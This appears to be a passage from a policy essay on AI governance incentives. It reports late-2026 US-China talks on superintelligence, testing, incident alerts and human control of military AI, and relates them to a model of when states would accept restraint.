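These comparisons don't estimate the odds that other states would comply, but they show how a government's priorities depend on how hard it expects safe AI to be. A state that expects it to be easy has most to fear from defeat by another state, while one that expects it to be very hard should want other states to stop almost as much as it wants to stop developing AI itself.

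### What governments said in late 2026

Governments were talking about AI risk in late 2026, but the two leading powers, the United States and China, had not agreed to limit development. In September, they agreed to begin talks by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two sides had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent said competition would continue.

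Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

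At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). He added that superintelligence had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi had called in July for open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities.

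Two AI executives have gone further than the American government. *Against Coercion* notes that in 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities when safety testing falls behind, though neither called for a complete freeze.

For most countries, this makes the shared-catastrophe columns more realistic than the original table. A state that accepted payment for restraint at the end of 2026 would be holding back while the two strongest developers continued. If it has little chance of reaching the frontier, it would lose little by accepting, but its restraint would not protect it from catastrophe. China's offer could also raise the price of restraint, because if an agreement barred members from using powerful open models, the state would want compensation for losing access to them too.

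For the United States and China, the original table or the costly breach is the better guide, since each could remove a large part of the risk if the other also stopped. The incident channel and shared testing methods might build some of the trust that an agreement would need. Chip controls could make an agreement harder. Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, but the United States, the leader here, has ruled out international limits.
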